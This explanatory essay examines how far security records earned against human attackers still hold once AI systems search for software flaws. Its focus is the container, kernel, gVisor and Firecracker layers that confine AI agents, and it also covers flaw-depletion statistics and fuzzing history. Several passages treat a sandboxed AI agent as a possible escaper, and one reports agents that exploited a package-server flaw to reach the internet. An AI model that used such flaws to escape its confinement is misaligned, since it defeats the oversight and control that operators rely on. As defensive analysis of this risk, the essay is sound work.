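# AI vulnerability discovery and the value of security records earned against human attackers

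## What a security record is and why AI agents' sandboxes depend on one

A security record is the history of attacks, audits and tests that a piece of software has survived. People treat it as evidence that the software is secure, and for large programs it is often the best evidence available. It shows that skilled attackers tried for years to break in and found little, and that the maintainers fixed the flaws that turned up. Between 2024 and 2026, AI systems began to find serious flaws in software with such records, including some of the software that companies use to confine AI agents. This raises the question of how strong this evidence is when the software earned its record against people but must now withstand an AI system that searches differently, and perhaps better.

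OpenBSD, a free operating system known mainly for its security, is a standard example of a system with a good security record. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that an AI model from Anthropic had found a 27-year-old flaw in it that would let a stranger crash an OpenBSD machine over the network.

OpenBSD's volunteers earned their reputation mostly by reading code. In the summer of 1996, a team of six to twelve auditors began going through every critical component file by file, fixing bugs even when no one could show that they affected security. By OpenBSD's own account, the team fixed thousands of security problems within about a year. After that it found far fewer, and the later ones tended to be "significantly more obscure or complicated". The project attributes this to diminishing returns, which could mean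 that little was left to find, or that the auditors had found most of what their method could detect. OpenBSD also reports that when the team discovered a new class of flaw, it often had to recheck code it had already passed, which hints at the second explanation.

### Flaws, exploits and what a record counts

A vulnerability, or flaw for short, lets someone make software do what its security rules forbid. An exploit is a working attack that uses one or more flaws. Turning a flaw into an exploit can take a long time or be impossible. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone finds or uses it. After the maintainers publish a fix, security researchers call the flaw an N-day, and it stays dangerous on every machine without the fix.

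Many of the flaws that matter here are memory errors, which are programming mistakes that make a program read or write outside the memory it set aside for some data, or keep using memory it has already released. C and C++ do not prevent these errors, and most operating systems and browsers are written largely in those languages. Some memory errors only crash the program, but others let an attacker choose what the program writes and where, and so take it over. Privilege escalation means gaining more rights on a machine than one started with, up to full control, which is called root access on Unix-like systems.

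These distinctions determine what a security record measures. OpenBSD's home page still carries the claim "Only two remote holes in the default install". The count rose from one to two in March 2007 (Lowe, 2007, *Remotely Exploitable Flaw in OpenBSD Found*) and has not changed since. A critical website, isopenbsdsecu.re, fairly objects that the count covers only flaws that let an outsider without an account run code on the machine. It excludes privilege escalation by someone already on the machine, crashes, flaws in software outside the default installation, and flaws that somebody found and kept secret. The 27-year-old flaw causes a crash, so it does not add to the count. OpenBSD also switches off non-essential services by default, which leaves a remote attacker little to attack on a newly installed machine.

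Unlike a remote attacker, an AI agent in a sandbox already runs code on the machine, because that is its job. The security record that matters for confining it is therefore the one against attackers who already have that access. Carlini and colleagues' results with the Linux kernel show how much this record can differ from the one against remote attackers. Their model, Claude Mythos Preview, found kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them. It did build nearly a dozen working exploits that gave a user already on the machine root access, each by chaining two to four flaws.

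### What each layer of a sandbox has to stop

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files and often use the web. A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the agent runs code without access to the systems around it. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives two reasons for using one. The model may make a mistake, or it may follow instructions that someone has planted in a file or web page (prompt injection).

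Human supervision was a weak substitute for a sandbox. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at first asked the developer's permission for each file change, command and network connection. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93 percent of these requests. The company then added a sandbox that lets the agent write in its own project folder and blocks the network by default, and the number of requests fell by 84 percent. Agents also depend on sandboxes in training, where they practise on real code in very large numbers of separate environments. The gVisor project (2026) describes how the Chinese company Tencent scaled up to millions of such sandboxes.

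Engineers build a sandbox from several isolation layers. In a simple version, the agent runs inside a container, the container runs on a virtual machine's kernel, and a virtual machine monitor runs the virtual machine on a physical computer, called the host. A network filter outside these layers handles any traffic allowed to leave. OpenAI's research environment in mid-2026 was built roughly this way, with a container for each run, a parent virtual machine, a separately controlled network boundary, and an internal server where agents could fetch software packages.

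The container is the innermost layer of the sandbox. It gives a group of programs their own view of the file system, running processes and the network, and is meant to keep the agent away from files, passwords and processes that belong to anyone else. NIST (2017), the US standards agency, describes the technology as operating system virtualization combined with software packaging. Containers need few computing resources because they share the host's kernel, but this sharing also weakens their isolation.

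A kernel is the core program of an operating system. It controls memory and hardware and decides what every other program may do, so it also enforces the container's restrictions on the agent. Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls, and each type of call runs kernel code on inputs that the agent can choose. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of 224 different system calls that a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs to run without problems. An operator can block some of them, but blocking too many breaks ordinary programs. If the code behind one of the remaining calls has an exploitable flaw, the agent can use it to take control of the kernel and escape the container.

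One remedy is to put another program between the agent and the kernel. gVisor, originally from Google, handles the agent's system calls itself and makes only a small set of calls to the kernel. An attacker has to break gVisor first, and even then can reach little of the kernel. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that an independent implementation is unlikely to share the kernel's flaws.

The other remedy is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, called the guest kernel. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, supplies the simulated hardware, such as a disk and a network card. Designers assume that a hostile program may already control the guest kernel, so the monitor, with help from the processor and the host's kernel, has to keep that program off the host and out of neighbouring virtual machines. A microVM is a virtual machine with almost everything optional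 removed. Firecracker, a monitor that Agache and colleagues built at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), starts a microVM in about an eighth of a second. It has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, an older general-purpose monitor. A further layer of protection, the jailer, allows Firecracker only 24 types of system call in case a guest breaks into it.

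The network filter stops an agent from sending data to arbitrary servers, downloading whatever it likes and reaching other machines. In Anthropic's design for Claude Code, the agent can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox and limits which internet domains the agent may contact. The proxy can also add passwords to outgoing requests, so that the agent never sees them. A flaw in the proxy would defeat the filter, and so would a permitted destination that forwards requests elsewhere. Anthropic's guide warns that the filter in its lightweight sandbox checks domain names but does not inspect encrypted traffic.

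### Why trust in the layers rests on their history

Engineers can measure how much memory an isolation layer uses and how fast it starts, but how well it isolates is harder to quantify. When Agache and colleagues chose a new layer for AWS Lambda, a service that runs code for hundreds of thousands of customers on shared machines, they set a target of 10 percent for overhead and wanted to run thousands of customer functions on one server. They wrote that isolation, however, remained "stubbornly qualitative". Anthropic's guide also grades its options in words, rating both gVisor and virtual machines "excellent (with correct setup)".

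Much of the confidence in a sandbox comes from the history of the software it is built on. Agache and colleagues reused parts of Linux partly because they were "well-proven in high-scale deployments", and rejected several much smaller monitors and hypervisors partly because they were less mature. They also cited Li and colleagues' finding that only 3 percent of kernel bugs lie in frequently used code, which is mostly the code that a monitor depends on. That figure includes only bugs that had already been found. gVisor's documentation also relies on past experience when it calls exploits against the supporting software of virtual machines "rare".

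People also trust these layers because of their design. Firecracker, for example, is small and written in Rust, which rules out most memory errors. A good design is a reason to expect fewer flaws than in a larger or older program, but engineers can't tell from it whether any remain. To judge that, they rely on what searches have found.

In 2026 searches turned up a good deal:

- In January AWS disclosed, in AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), a flaw in the jailer that could allow the overwriting of files on the host.
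- In April came AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a memory error in Firecracker itself, which Anthropic had reported. A guest with root access in its own virtual machine could crash the monitor and might be able to run code on the host. Running code required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel, and the faulty component is off unless an operator turns it on. AWS fixed the flaw and said that none of its services were affected.
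- In July the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim published a 16-year-old flaw in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that Firecracker and many clouds use to run virtual machines. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026), it threatens hosts that accept untrusted guests and let them run virtual machines of their own. Google paid $250,000 for it, as the headline of Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) has it.

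Carlini and colleagues described a memory error in a monitor that they did not name. It may be the same one that AWS fixed in April. This monitor was also written in a memory-safe language, but the error was in code that handles raw memory directly, which the language does not protect. Every monitor needs some code of this kind. Their model failed to turn the error into a working exploit.

### The argument in premises

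The worry about AI agents and their sandboxes can be stated as a short argument. Here, a searcher is any person, tool or AI model that looks for flaws.

1. A layer's security record reflects searches by people and by the tools that people had.
2. AI systems find flaws that those searches missed.
3. An agent inside the sandbox may itself be a searcher of this kind.
4. So the record overstates how well the layer will confine that agent.

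Until about 2024, security records were, almost by definition, earned against human attackers. People searching for vulnerabilities already relied heavily on automated tools, including fuzzers, which run software on huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for failures. AI models have since joined the search, and a record that includes their work is stronger, by an amount that depends on which models were used and how extensively they searched.

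The claim that AI finds flaws others missed is more disputed. In their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic had shown the public "a highlight reel" and had not said how often its model flagged sound code as faulty. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how typical the published examples are or how much skilled human labour each one took. This weakens large claims about efficiency. It does less damage to the claim that AI finds what others missed, which requires only that some of the flaws be real, old and previously unreported, as the OpenBSD flaw is.

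OpenAI reported that in July 2026, confined agents in its own security tests exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal package server and reached the public internet.

The conclusion concerns evidence. A kernel or a monitor might contain no exploitable flaw at all and still have a record that proves less than its users assumed. Nor does the argument give the size of the overstatement, which could be trivial for one layer and serious for another. Its critics have three main replies:

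- Many of the flaws that AI finds are ones that nobody can exploit.
- AI also repairs software, so the searches that expose old flaws leave fewer of them behind.
- A confined agent searches under worse conditions than a tester, who has the source code, a copy of the target to experiment on and a crash oracle, a tool that reports automatically when an input has triggered a real memory error.

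## How much a long period without discovered flaws proves

When nobody has reported a serious flaw in a program for years, it is unclear whether few flaws are left or searchers have found most of those they know how to find. The same doubt applies to OpenBSD's audit.

In *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, a post to the Bugtraq security mailing list, Christey (2006) wrote that a long history of bugs is a poor guide to how secure a product is now. He preferred to ask how extensively the software had been audited, by whom, and how complex the discovered flaws were. Cowan (2006) replied that past performance is often one of the best predictors available, and that security changes only when some outside factor does, such as a change of maintainer. Both have a point, since Cowan's prediction works while conditions stay the same, and those conditions include who is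 searching for flaws.

### Discovery rates

A simple model makes this precise. Give each flaw i a discovery rate rᵢ, the average number of times a year that the present searchers would come across it. If they keep searching in the same way, the chance that the flaw is still undiscovered after t years is exp(−rᵢt). Adding up over all flaws gives two quantities:

- expected number of flaws left = Σ exp(−rᵢt)
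- expected discoveries per year = Σ rᵢ exp(−rᵢt)

A flaw that is very hard to find counts almost fully in the first sum and hardly at all in the second. Outsiders see only discoveries, which make up the second sum, so they have to guess at the first.

A hypothetical program has 100 flaws. Sixty are fairly easy to find, each with a discovery rate of 0.3 a year, and 40 are hard, each with a rate of 0.01. The maintainers fix every flaw anyone finds and add no new ones.

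| Years of searching | Easy flaws left | Hard flaws left | Discoveries per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 18.4 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 38.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 36.2 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 32.7 | 0.4 |

After 20 years, discoveries have fallen by 98 percent, but a third of the flaws, about 33, remain. If a new searcher then starts finding each hard flaw at a rate of 1 a year, it will find about 21 of them in its first year. The old searchers would probably have found none or one in that time.

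The number of hard flaws is always unknown, which makes a slowdown in discoveries even weaker evidence of security. If the program had 400 hard flaws instead of 40, each ten times harder to find (a rate of 0.001), the old searchers would find about 68 flaws in 20 years instead of 67, and discoveries would again slow to about 0.4 a year. Nobody could tell the two programs apart by their histories, but the first would have 33 flaws left and the second about 392.

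The history is much better evidence about the easier flaws. A flaw with a discovery rate of 0.15 a year has about a 5 percent chance of going undiscovered for 20 years, because exp(−0.15 × 20) is about 0.05. So after 20 years it is reasonable to believe that most flaws these searchers would typically find within six or seven years are gone.

### The rule of three and the Good-Turing estimate

Statisticians have a rule for estimating how likely an event could be when they have never observed it. If the event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n. The true probability is therefore below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, meaning that a higher probability would have produced a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events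 that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to doctors reading reports of operations without complications. If 300 patients have had no complications, the risk could still be as high as 1 percent.

The rule of three also applies to periods of time. OpenBSD's count of remote holes has not risen for nearly 20 years. Dividing 3 by 20 gives an upper bound of 0.15 new holes a year, or one every six or seven years. This is a very good record for an operating system, but it is still consistent with a better than even chance of another hole within a decade, even if the next 20 years of searching resemble the last 20.

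Testing alone is an impractical way to show that software meets much stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this argument about safety-critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They wrote that requirements for the most critical roles often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, more often because nobody can demonstrate that a system meets them than because nobody can build one that does. A common target for the most critical functions of an airliner is at most one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to support that claim, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

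When testing has produced some failures, the Good-Turing estimate is a better tool than the rule of three. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and triggered 50 different failures, four of them only once, the chance that its next input triggers a new failure is about four in a million. The reasoning is that if several rare failures have each turned up once, others about as rare have probably not turned up yet.

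A fuzzer can count how often it finds the same flaw. Public vulnerability databases are less suitable for this because maintainers usually fix a flaw after the first report, so we can't see how many other people would have found it.

Both methods predict the next result of the same search. The rule of three requires trials that are independent and resemble future use, and Good-Turing requires the next input to come from the same source as the earlier ones. Changing the searcher breaks these conditions. In the invented example, the old searchers' results would support a forecast of 0.4 discoveries for the coming year, which would be a good forecast of what they would find, but the new searcher finds more than 50 times that number.

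Even human auditors may not have searched independently. In a 2004 mailing-list exchange with Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, his critic Thor Lancelot Simon argued that people experienced in a field tend to think in similar ways and so find the same bugs. Rescorla did not think this followed. If Simon was right, a thousand auditors provide far fewer than a thousand independent trials, and they may all overlook much the same places.

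### How quickly discoveries fall in real software

Real programs have flaws of every degree of difficulty, which changes how the rate of discovery falls as testing continues. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) starts from Adams's earlier measurements of IBM mainframe operating systems. Each bug should survive t tests with probability exp(−Eᵢt), where Eᵢ is the share of tests that trigger it. In large systems, though, the chance that the t-th test fails falls as k/t, for some constant k, which is far slower than an exponential decline.

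Brady and colleagues showed that the many exponential curves add up to k/t over a wide range if there are about as many bugs in each tenfold range of difficulty. Testing exhausts the easiest range, then the next, and each takes ten times as long as the one before. Every doubling of total testing therefore removes about the same number of bugs, so going from 10 years to 20 finds about as many as going from 5 to 10. Researchers have since measured a similar exponential growth in the amount of fuzzing needed to find more bugs.

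Brady and colleagues called one of their results a version of Murphy's law: testing removes only as many bugs as it must for the software to pass the tests. Bugs outside the testers' focus remain. The researchers had also seen in their own software development that a debugging team usually makes rapid progress and soon reaches diminishing returns, but that when the "tested" software goes to another tester, that person often finds several important bugs quickly.

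The k/t formula gives a rough forecast for a searcher that is only faster. Suppose people have searched a program for 20 years and now find 0.4 flaws a year, so k is about 8. A system that searches in the same way but a hundred times as fast would add a hundred years of work in one year. Total searching would grow sixfold, so the formula predicts about 14 new flaws (8 × ln 6). But if the system also recognises mistakes that earlier searchers overlooked, its discovery rates are different and cannot be calculated from the earlier history.

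These are models of bugs in general. Whether security flaws in particular run out is a question for data, and the first serious attempt to answer it was discouraging. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, wanted to know whether the effort of finding and publishing flaws paid off, which it could do only if the supply shrank noticeably. He used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, and looked at the data in two ways:

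- **By program.** He followed Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 from their release dates. They had between 39 and 111 known flaws each. Neither straight lines nor exponential curves showed a significant decline in discoveries for any of them.
- **By age of the flaw.** He estimated when each of 1,391 flaws had first appeared and grouped those from 1997 to 2000 by year. Only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

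When Rescorla ignored the biases in the data, all of which favoured depletion, he got a half-life of about two and a half years. He concluded only that the data could not exclude a constant rate of discovery, not that flaws never run out. The samples were small and noisy, so a moderate decline could easily have gone unnoticed.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) replied with better data from OpenBSD, where depletion ought to be easier to see. They chose it because its developers had long put security first and its full source history was public. They traced 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 to the releases that introduced them. Of these, 62 percent were already present in version 2.3, the first release in the study. Reports of these oldest flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop.

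The supply of undiscovered flaws shrank, but slowly. Half of the old flaws that were found had gone undiscovered for at least 2.6 years. Simple exponential curves did not fit the data, which is expected if some flaws are much harder to find than others. Ozment and Schechter tried seven models, and only one passed their tests. In that model, the discovery rate eventually falls as k/t. They used it to estimate that searchers had found about 68 percent of the old flaws, which would leave roughly 40.

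In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years and 263 flaws. They also found that OpenBSD had become more secure, although its newly written code was not reliably better than before. Even with a cautious way of dating flaws, one in ten had lasted more than 7.3 years. They measured "residual" flaws at each date by counting those found later, which leaves out every flaw that nobody had found by 2020. One of these is the 27-year-old flaw that Carlini and colleagues reported in April 2026. It was in the code from about 1999, through most of Ozment and Schechter's study period and two decades of the longer one, but appears in neither count.

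None of these studies could measure effort. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that vulnerability reports do not record how many people searched, for how long, or how skilled they were. A fall from 58 reports to 28 could mean that flaws had become scarcer or that fewer people were looking. Conversely, a flat curve like those in Rescorla's data could hide real depletion if more people joined the search each year. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, give some reason to take this problem seriously. In 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software, they found that the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes, so counts of fixed flaws partly reflect the amount of labour.

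### Flaws that somebody has found and kept

A public record also omits flaws that people find and keep secret. There is little data on these, but the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, obtained some from a private group that found flaws and built exploits for them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) analysed 207 of these exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, and checked whether anyone else had since published the flaw each one used.

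An exploit lasted an estimated 6.9 years on average from the group's discovery of the flaw to its publication. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. When the data ends in March 2016, 66 of the exploits still relied on publicly unknown flaws in software that was being maintained. While the flaws stayed secret, the software's public record made it look more secure than it was.

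Rediscovery was correspondingly rare. In a typical year, outsiders found and published about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the group's stockpile. A constant rate that matched the 6.9-year average would give about 13 percent, so the two estimates, which come from different calculations, are not fully consistent. The share also depends heavily on the interval, ranging from less than 1 percent over 90 days to 40 percent over the full 14 years.

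Low rediscovery could mean that there are many flaws, so that two searchers rarely find the same one, or that each flaw is very hard to find. Ablon and Bogart allowed for both. In the invented program above, both are true. The old searchers find one of its 33 remaining flaws about every three years, but any particular flaw would take them a century on average. This favours attackers, who need only one flaw, over defenders, who would have to find that same flaw to stop them.

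Ablon and Bogart suggested another possible cause, which is that private groups may look for different flaws than public researchers do and use different techniques. Fuzzing, for example, often finds different flaws than manual analysis does. If so, discovery rates differed a good deal between kinds of searcher well before anyone used AI models to look for flaws.

The study's data comes from one group, and RAND could compare it only with public knowledge. Ablon said in a conference presentation that comparing several private collections would be ideal and that the results apply only to similar collections. If a foreign intelligence service had found the same flaw and kept quiet, RAND would have counted it as undiscovered, so the real rediscovery rate was probably higher than reported.

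Some flaws also disappear without anybody noticing them. Twenty-one of the 207 exploits stopped working on current versions because developers had rewritten the code for other reasons. Researchers told RAND that most of their exploits stopped working this way. Such rewrites make the software safer without adding a discovery to its record, so a slow rate of discovery can also understate how much the software has improved.

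### Whether flaws that are hard to find are also hard to use

All this would matter less if the remaining flaws were mostly harmless, and there is reason to think some are. Christey noticed that the later flaws in Sendmail, a mail server with a notorious history, were complex and hard to spot, like OpenBSD's. Exploiting such flaws often requires several conditions to hold at once. Carlini and colleagues' model also failed to exploit the remote kernel flaws it found.

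The older data gives the objection little support. Rescorla repeated his analysis using only flaws that ICAT rated as highly severe. If searchers had quickly found the dangerous flaws and left the trivial ones, the severe flaws should have run out sooner than flaws overall, but they ran out slightly more slowly.

In RAND's data, the median time to build an exploit after someone had found the flaw was 22 days, and only about 10 percent took more than 90. Ablon and Bogart found no sign that this time was related to how long the flaw then stayed secret. Flaws that outsiders missed for a decade were apparently no harder to turn into working attacks than flaws they found within a year. But the sample contains only flaws that the group managed to exploit. It leaves out any that the group found but gave up on, and hard-to-find flaws might be overrepresented among those.

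Some flaws are hard to discover because only a very unusual input triggers them, but this adds little to the difficulty of using them. This rarity protects ordinary users, who will almost never produce such an input by accident, but an attacker who knows the input can send it every time.

Other flaws stay hidden because they depend on circumstances the attacker does not control, such as an unusual configuration or a feature that few people turn on. These flaws are harder to exploit. The memory error in Firecracker was partly of this kind, because it lay in an optional component. An AI agent in a sandbox can choose nearly everything about the inputs it sends to the kernel, but it usually cannot control how the operator configured the host.

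## How coverage-guided fuzzing overturned earlier security records

Coverage-guided fuzzing is the closest precedent for AI vulnerability discovery. It began to spread around 2014 and soon found thousands of flaws in programs that people had used and tested for many years. Engineers have now run it for over a decade, so there is evidence of what happened to those programs afterwards.

### How the algorithm works

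Blind fuzzing, the oldest kind, tests programs with random input. According to *Raise or Check?* (2026), Miller and colleagues fed random strings to 88 programs in the early 1990s and crashed more than 24 percent of them. But blind fuzzing rarely reaches code deep inside a program, because most programs reject malformed data at the first few checks.

A coverage-guided fuzzer uses feedback from the program to get further. Before testing, the compiler adds instructions that record which branches each run takes, a branch being one of the paths a program can follow at a decision. The fuzzer then repeats a short loop:

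1. Pick an input from a stored set, which starts with a few examples called seeds.
2. Change it slightly at random.
3. Run the program on the changed input and record which branches it reaches.
4. If it reaches a branch that no earlier input reached, add it to the set. Otherwise, discard it.
5. If the program fails, save the input for the developers.

Suppose a program has a flaw that only appears when an input begins with the letters FUZZ, and the program checks them one at a time:

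```
if byte 1 is "F"
    if byte 2 is "U"
        if byte 3 is "Z"
            if byte 4 is "Z"
                fail
```

A byte has 256 possible values, so blind guessing needs about 4.3 billion tries on average (256⁴) to get four letters right. A coverage-guided fuzzer that starts with four wrong bytes and sets one random byte to a random value on each try will get the first letter right after about 1,024 tries (4 positions × 256 values). That input reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and can build on it. Even if the fuzzer picks evenly from all its stored inputs, it needs only about 10,000 tries to get all four letters.

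This works because the program checks the letters separately. If it compared all four in one operation, a partly correct input would reach no new branch, and the fuzzer would again need billions of tries. Some newer fuzzers avoid this problem by recording the values a program compares.

Fuzzers also need a way to detect failures. Many memory errors do not crash a program immediately, so testers usually add a crash oracle such as AddressSanitizer.

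### From AFL to OSS-Fuzz

American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), by the security researcher Michal Zalewski, made this method popular. The developers of SQLite, a widely used database engine, call it the first practical fuzzer of its type and date it to 2014. Google's libFuzzer followed in 2015. AFL normally runs a whole program, whereas libFuzzer calls chosen functions inside one, so someone first has to write a harness, a short piece of code that passes the fuzzer's inputs to those functions.

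Google's syzkaller applies the method to kernels, generating sequences of system calls from human-written descriptions. An agent in a container can attack the kernel through the same calls, so syzkaller's results are part of the security record that matters for sandboxes. Since 2017, a service named syzbot has run syzkaller continuously on new versions of Linux. *Syzbot 7 years of continuous kernel fuzzing* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2023) put the number of bugs it had reported to the kernel's developers at about 6,000. *Syzbot BoF (2025)* (Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, 2025) put the total at more than 13,500.

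In December 2016, Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service for fuzzing other open-source software. After five months it was running 10 trillion test inputs a day on 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017). By May 2025 it had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to the latest totals on the project's page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*. By August 2025 it covered 1,320 projects.

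Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, measured how quickly OSS-Fuzz found bugs. They studied about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions on 878 projects, most of which ran one session a day. OSS-Fuzz found a bug in almost 36 percent of the projects in the first session and in 20 percent in the second. The rate fell below 5 percent by the 26th session and then stayed around 2.2 percent, or about eight bug-finding sessions a year for an average project.

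The first few fuzzing sessions show that earlier testing of many projects had proved little about how well they would withstand fuzzing. The later rate of bug discovery is harder to interpret because the projects kept adding code. Shirai and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Zhu and colleagues that recent changes had introduced 77 percent of the bugs that fuzzing found. The count by Shirai and colleagues also includes bugs that don't affect security.

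### SQLite's two security records

SQLite had an unusually good record before AFL. Its developers have written about 590 times as much test code as program code. Their tests simulate memory shortages, disk errors and power cuts, repeating each operation with the failure at a different point. One set of tests takes every branch in SQLite's core in both directions and also meets a stricter standard, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each part of a compound condition can change the outcome on its own. The exact figures are recent, but the project had focused on MC/DC for much of its history.

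Zalewski's *Finding bugs in SQLite, the easy way* (2015) describes trying AFL on SQLite. He began with a list of SQL keywords and one simple test case, which led to some bugs. He then used the SQLite developers' large collection of handwritten tests as seeds instead, trimmed to about 550 small files. AFL soon found more bugs, and he ended up with 22 inputs that made SQLite fail. The whole job took about 30 minutes of his own work.

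In *several issues in SQLite*, a report to a security mailing list, Zalewski (2015) singled out three of the bugs, including one that wrote past the end of a buffer. He thought the other 19 were "probably less interesting" because they required privileged commands, could only crash the program, or corrupted unimportant memory. The run therefore found serious flaws that a very thorough test programme had missed, though it did not show that SQLite was full of them.

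One reason is that a branch can work with the value used in a test and fail with another. The coverage figure also excludes SQLite's extensions, and at least one of Zalewski's inputs used the full-text search extension. The developers also point to their own method, MC/DC, which discourages defensive checks because a check for something that should never happen creates a branch that no test can reach. In their experience, MC/DC makes code robust in normal use, and fuzzing makes it robust against malicious attack. SQLite's early record was mainly evidence of robustness in normal use.

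Richard Hipp, SQLite's lead developer, fixed each bug within a couple of hours of the report. The project made AFL a standard part of its testing with version 3.8.10, in May 2015. That month an AFL user wrote in *Fuzz SQLite* (2015), a mailing-list thread, that four days of fuzzing SQLite had found nothing. Zalewski replied that this was to be expected because the developers had fixed around 60 issues he had reported and were now running AFL continuously.

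This new record was strong evidence about AFL used in the ordinary way, but other fuzzers kept finding flaws:

- The Fuzzing Project's *Two invalid read errors / heap overflows in SQLite* (2015) reported two more memory errors in the version that contained Zalewski's fixes.
- OSS-Fuzz found eight potential vulnerabilities in its first five months.
- In November 2018 security researchers found five flaws, which they named Magellan and used to attack Chrome and Google Home. They later found seven more, according to HITB's *Exploring and Exploiting the SQLite*, a conference abstract. Google had already been running several specialised fuzzers on SQLite.

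In late 2018 SQLite's developers began using their own fuzzer, dbsqlfuzz. Earlier fuzzers changed either the SQL commands or the database file, but dbsqlfuzz changes both at once, so it finds errors the others missed. It runs at least 500 million tests a day. The developers write that bug reports from outside fuzzers have since "all but stopped", and that OSS-Fuzz now finds problems only in new code. AI systems later found more flaws in SQLite.

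### Why more computing power finds few new flaws

SQLite's history suggests that changing the fuzzer matters more than running the same one for longer. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how much a longer or larger search helps by running AFL and libFuzzer on almost 300 programs and calculating what each would have found with more machines. They found that finding the same flaws twice as fast takes twice as many machines, but finding each additional flaw in the same time multiplies the number of machines needed.

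In their hypothetical example, Google has fuzzed its software on 25,000 machines until a month of searching finds nothing new. It then uses 2.5 million machines, 100 times as many, and in a month finds five more critical flaws, which it fixes. An attacker with the same fuzzer who wanted to find another five in a month would need at least 250 million machines, 100 times as many as Google used.

The explanation is that some flaws are vastly harder to find than others, which is also how Brady and colleagues explained the pattern in software testing in general. Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by rescaling the times in their data, and assumed that the machines could share results instantly. Real machines can't, so the search would take more computing than they estimated.

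This helps defenders up to a point. Once they have fixed what a fuzzer can find with a reasonable amount of computing, an attacker can't get much further by running the same fuzzer on more computers. But when Böhme and Falk asked practitioners for their views, several said the answer was a better fuzzer. Cornelius Aschermann, a fuzzing researcher, pointed out that how hard a bug is to find is not fixed, and that better ways of changing inputs and better feedback can cut the computing needed by orders of magnitude. Zalewski had shown how little work such an improvement could take when he replaced one simple query with SQLite's own tests.

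### What fuzzers miss

Some flaws survive because nobody has written a harness connecting the fuzzer to the code that contains them. In December 2024 a researcher at GitHub found 29 flaws in GStreamer, a media framework that OSS-Fuzz had tested for seven years. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains that GStreamer had only two active harnesses, which together reached about 19 percent of its code. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 139. The researcher also found a critical flaw in DjVuLibre, a library that Ubuntu's document viewer used by default but OSS-Fuzz did not test. Years of fuzzing are therefore weak evidence of a program's security unless one also knows how much of its code the fuzzer reached.

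This may also have happened with KVM in the Linux kernel. Nogikh and colleagues described an effort to fuzz KVM more thoroughly, with new support for nested virtualization, in which a guest runs its own virtual machines. The 16-year-old KVM flaw that Kim published threatened hosts that allow nested virtualization, and it may have lasted so long partly because fuzzers had rarely exercised that code.

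Other flaws are in code that fuzzers run all the time, but they appear only with particular values. GitHub's researcher gives the example of a web server function that a fuzzer had executed 1,910 times without a failure. The function divides by zero if one field in a request is exactly 4,312. Full branch coverage does not help find this flaw, because every value takes the same path.

Carlini and colleagues' model found a similar flaw in FFmpeg, a video library. FFmpeg numbers the sections, or slices, of each video frame, and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". If a frame has 65,536 slices, one of them is numbered 65,535, and the program writes outside its memory. Normal videos have only a handful of slices per frame, and adding more gives a fuzzer almost no sign that it is getting closer to the flaw. Carlini and colleagues write that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the flaw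 since 2010, but they think it would be hard to exploit.

Fuzzers can also miss flaws that take a large input or a long time to trigger, because they are designed to run tests quickly. They typically allow each test only a few milliseconds and restrict the size of inputs, to about a megabyte in AFL's case. One flaw in libxml2, a library for reading XML files, needs an input of more than two gigabytes. Another, in the PDF library Poppler, took 12 hours to trigger, which also made it impractical to exploit.

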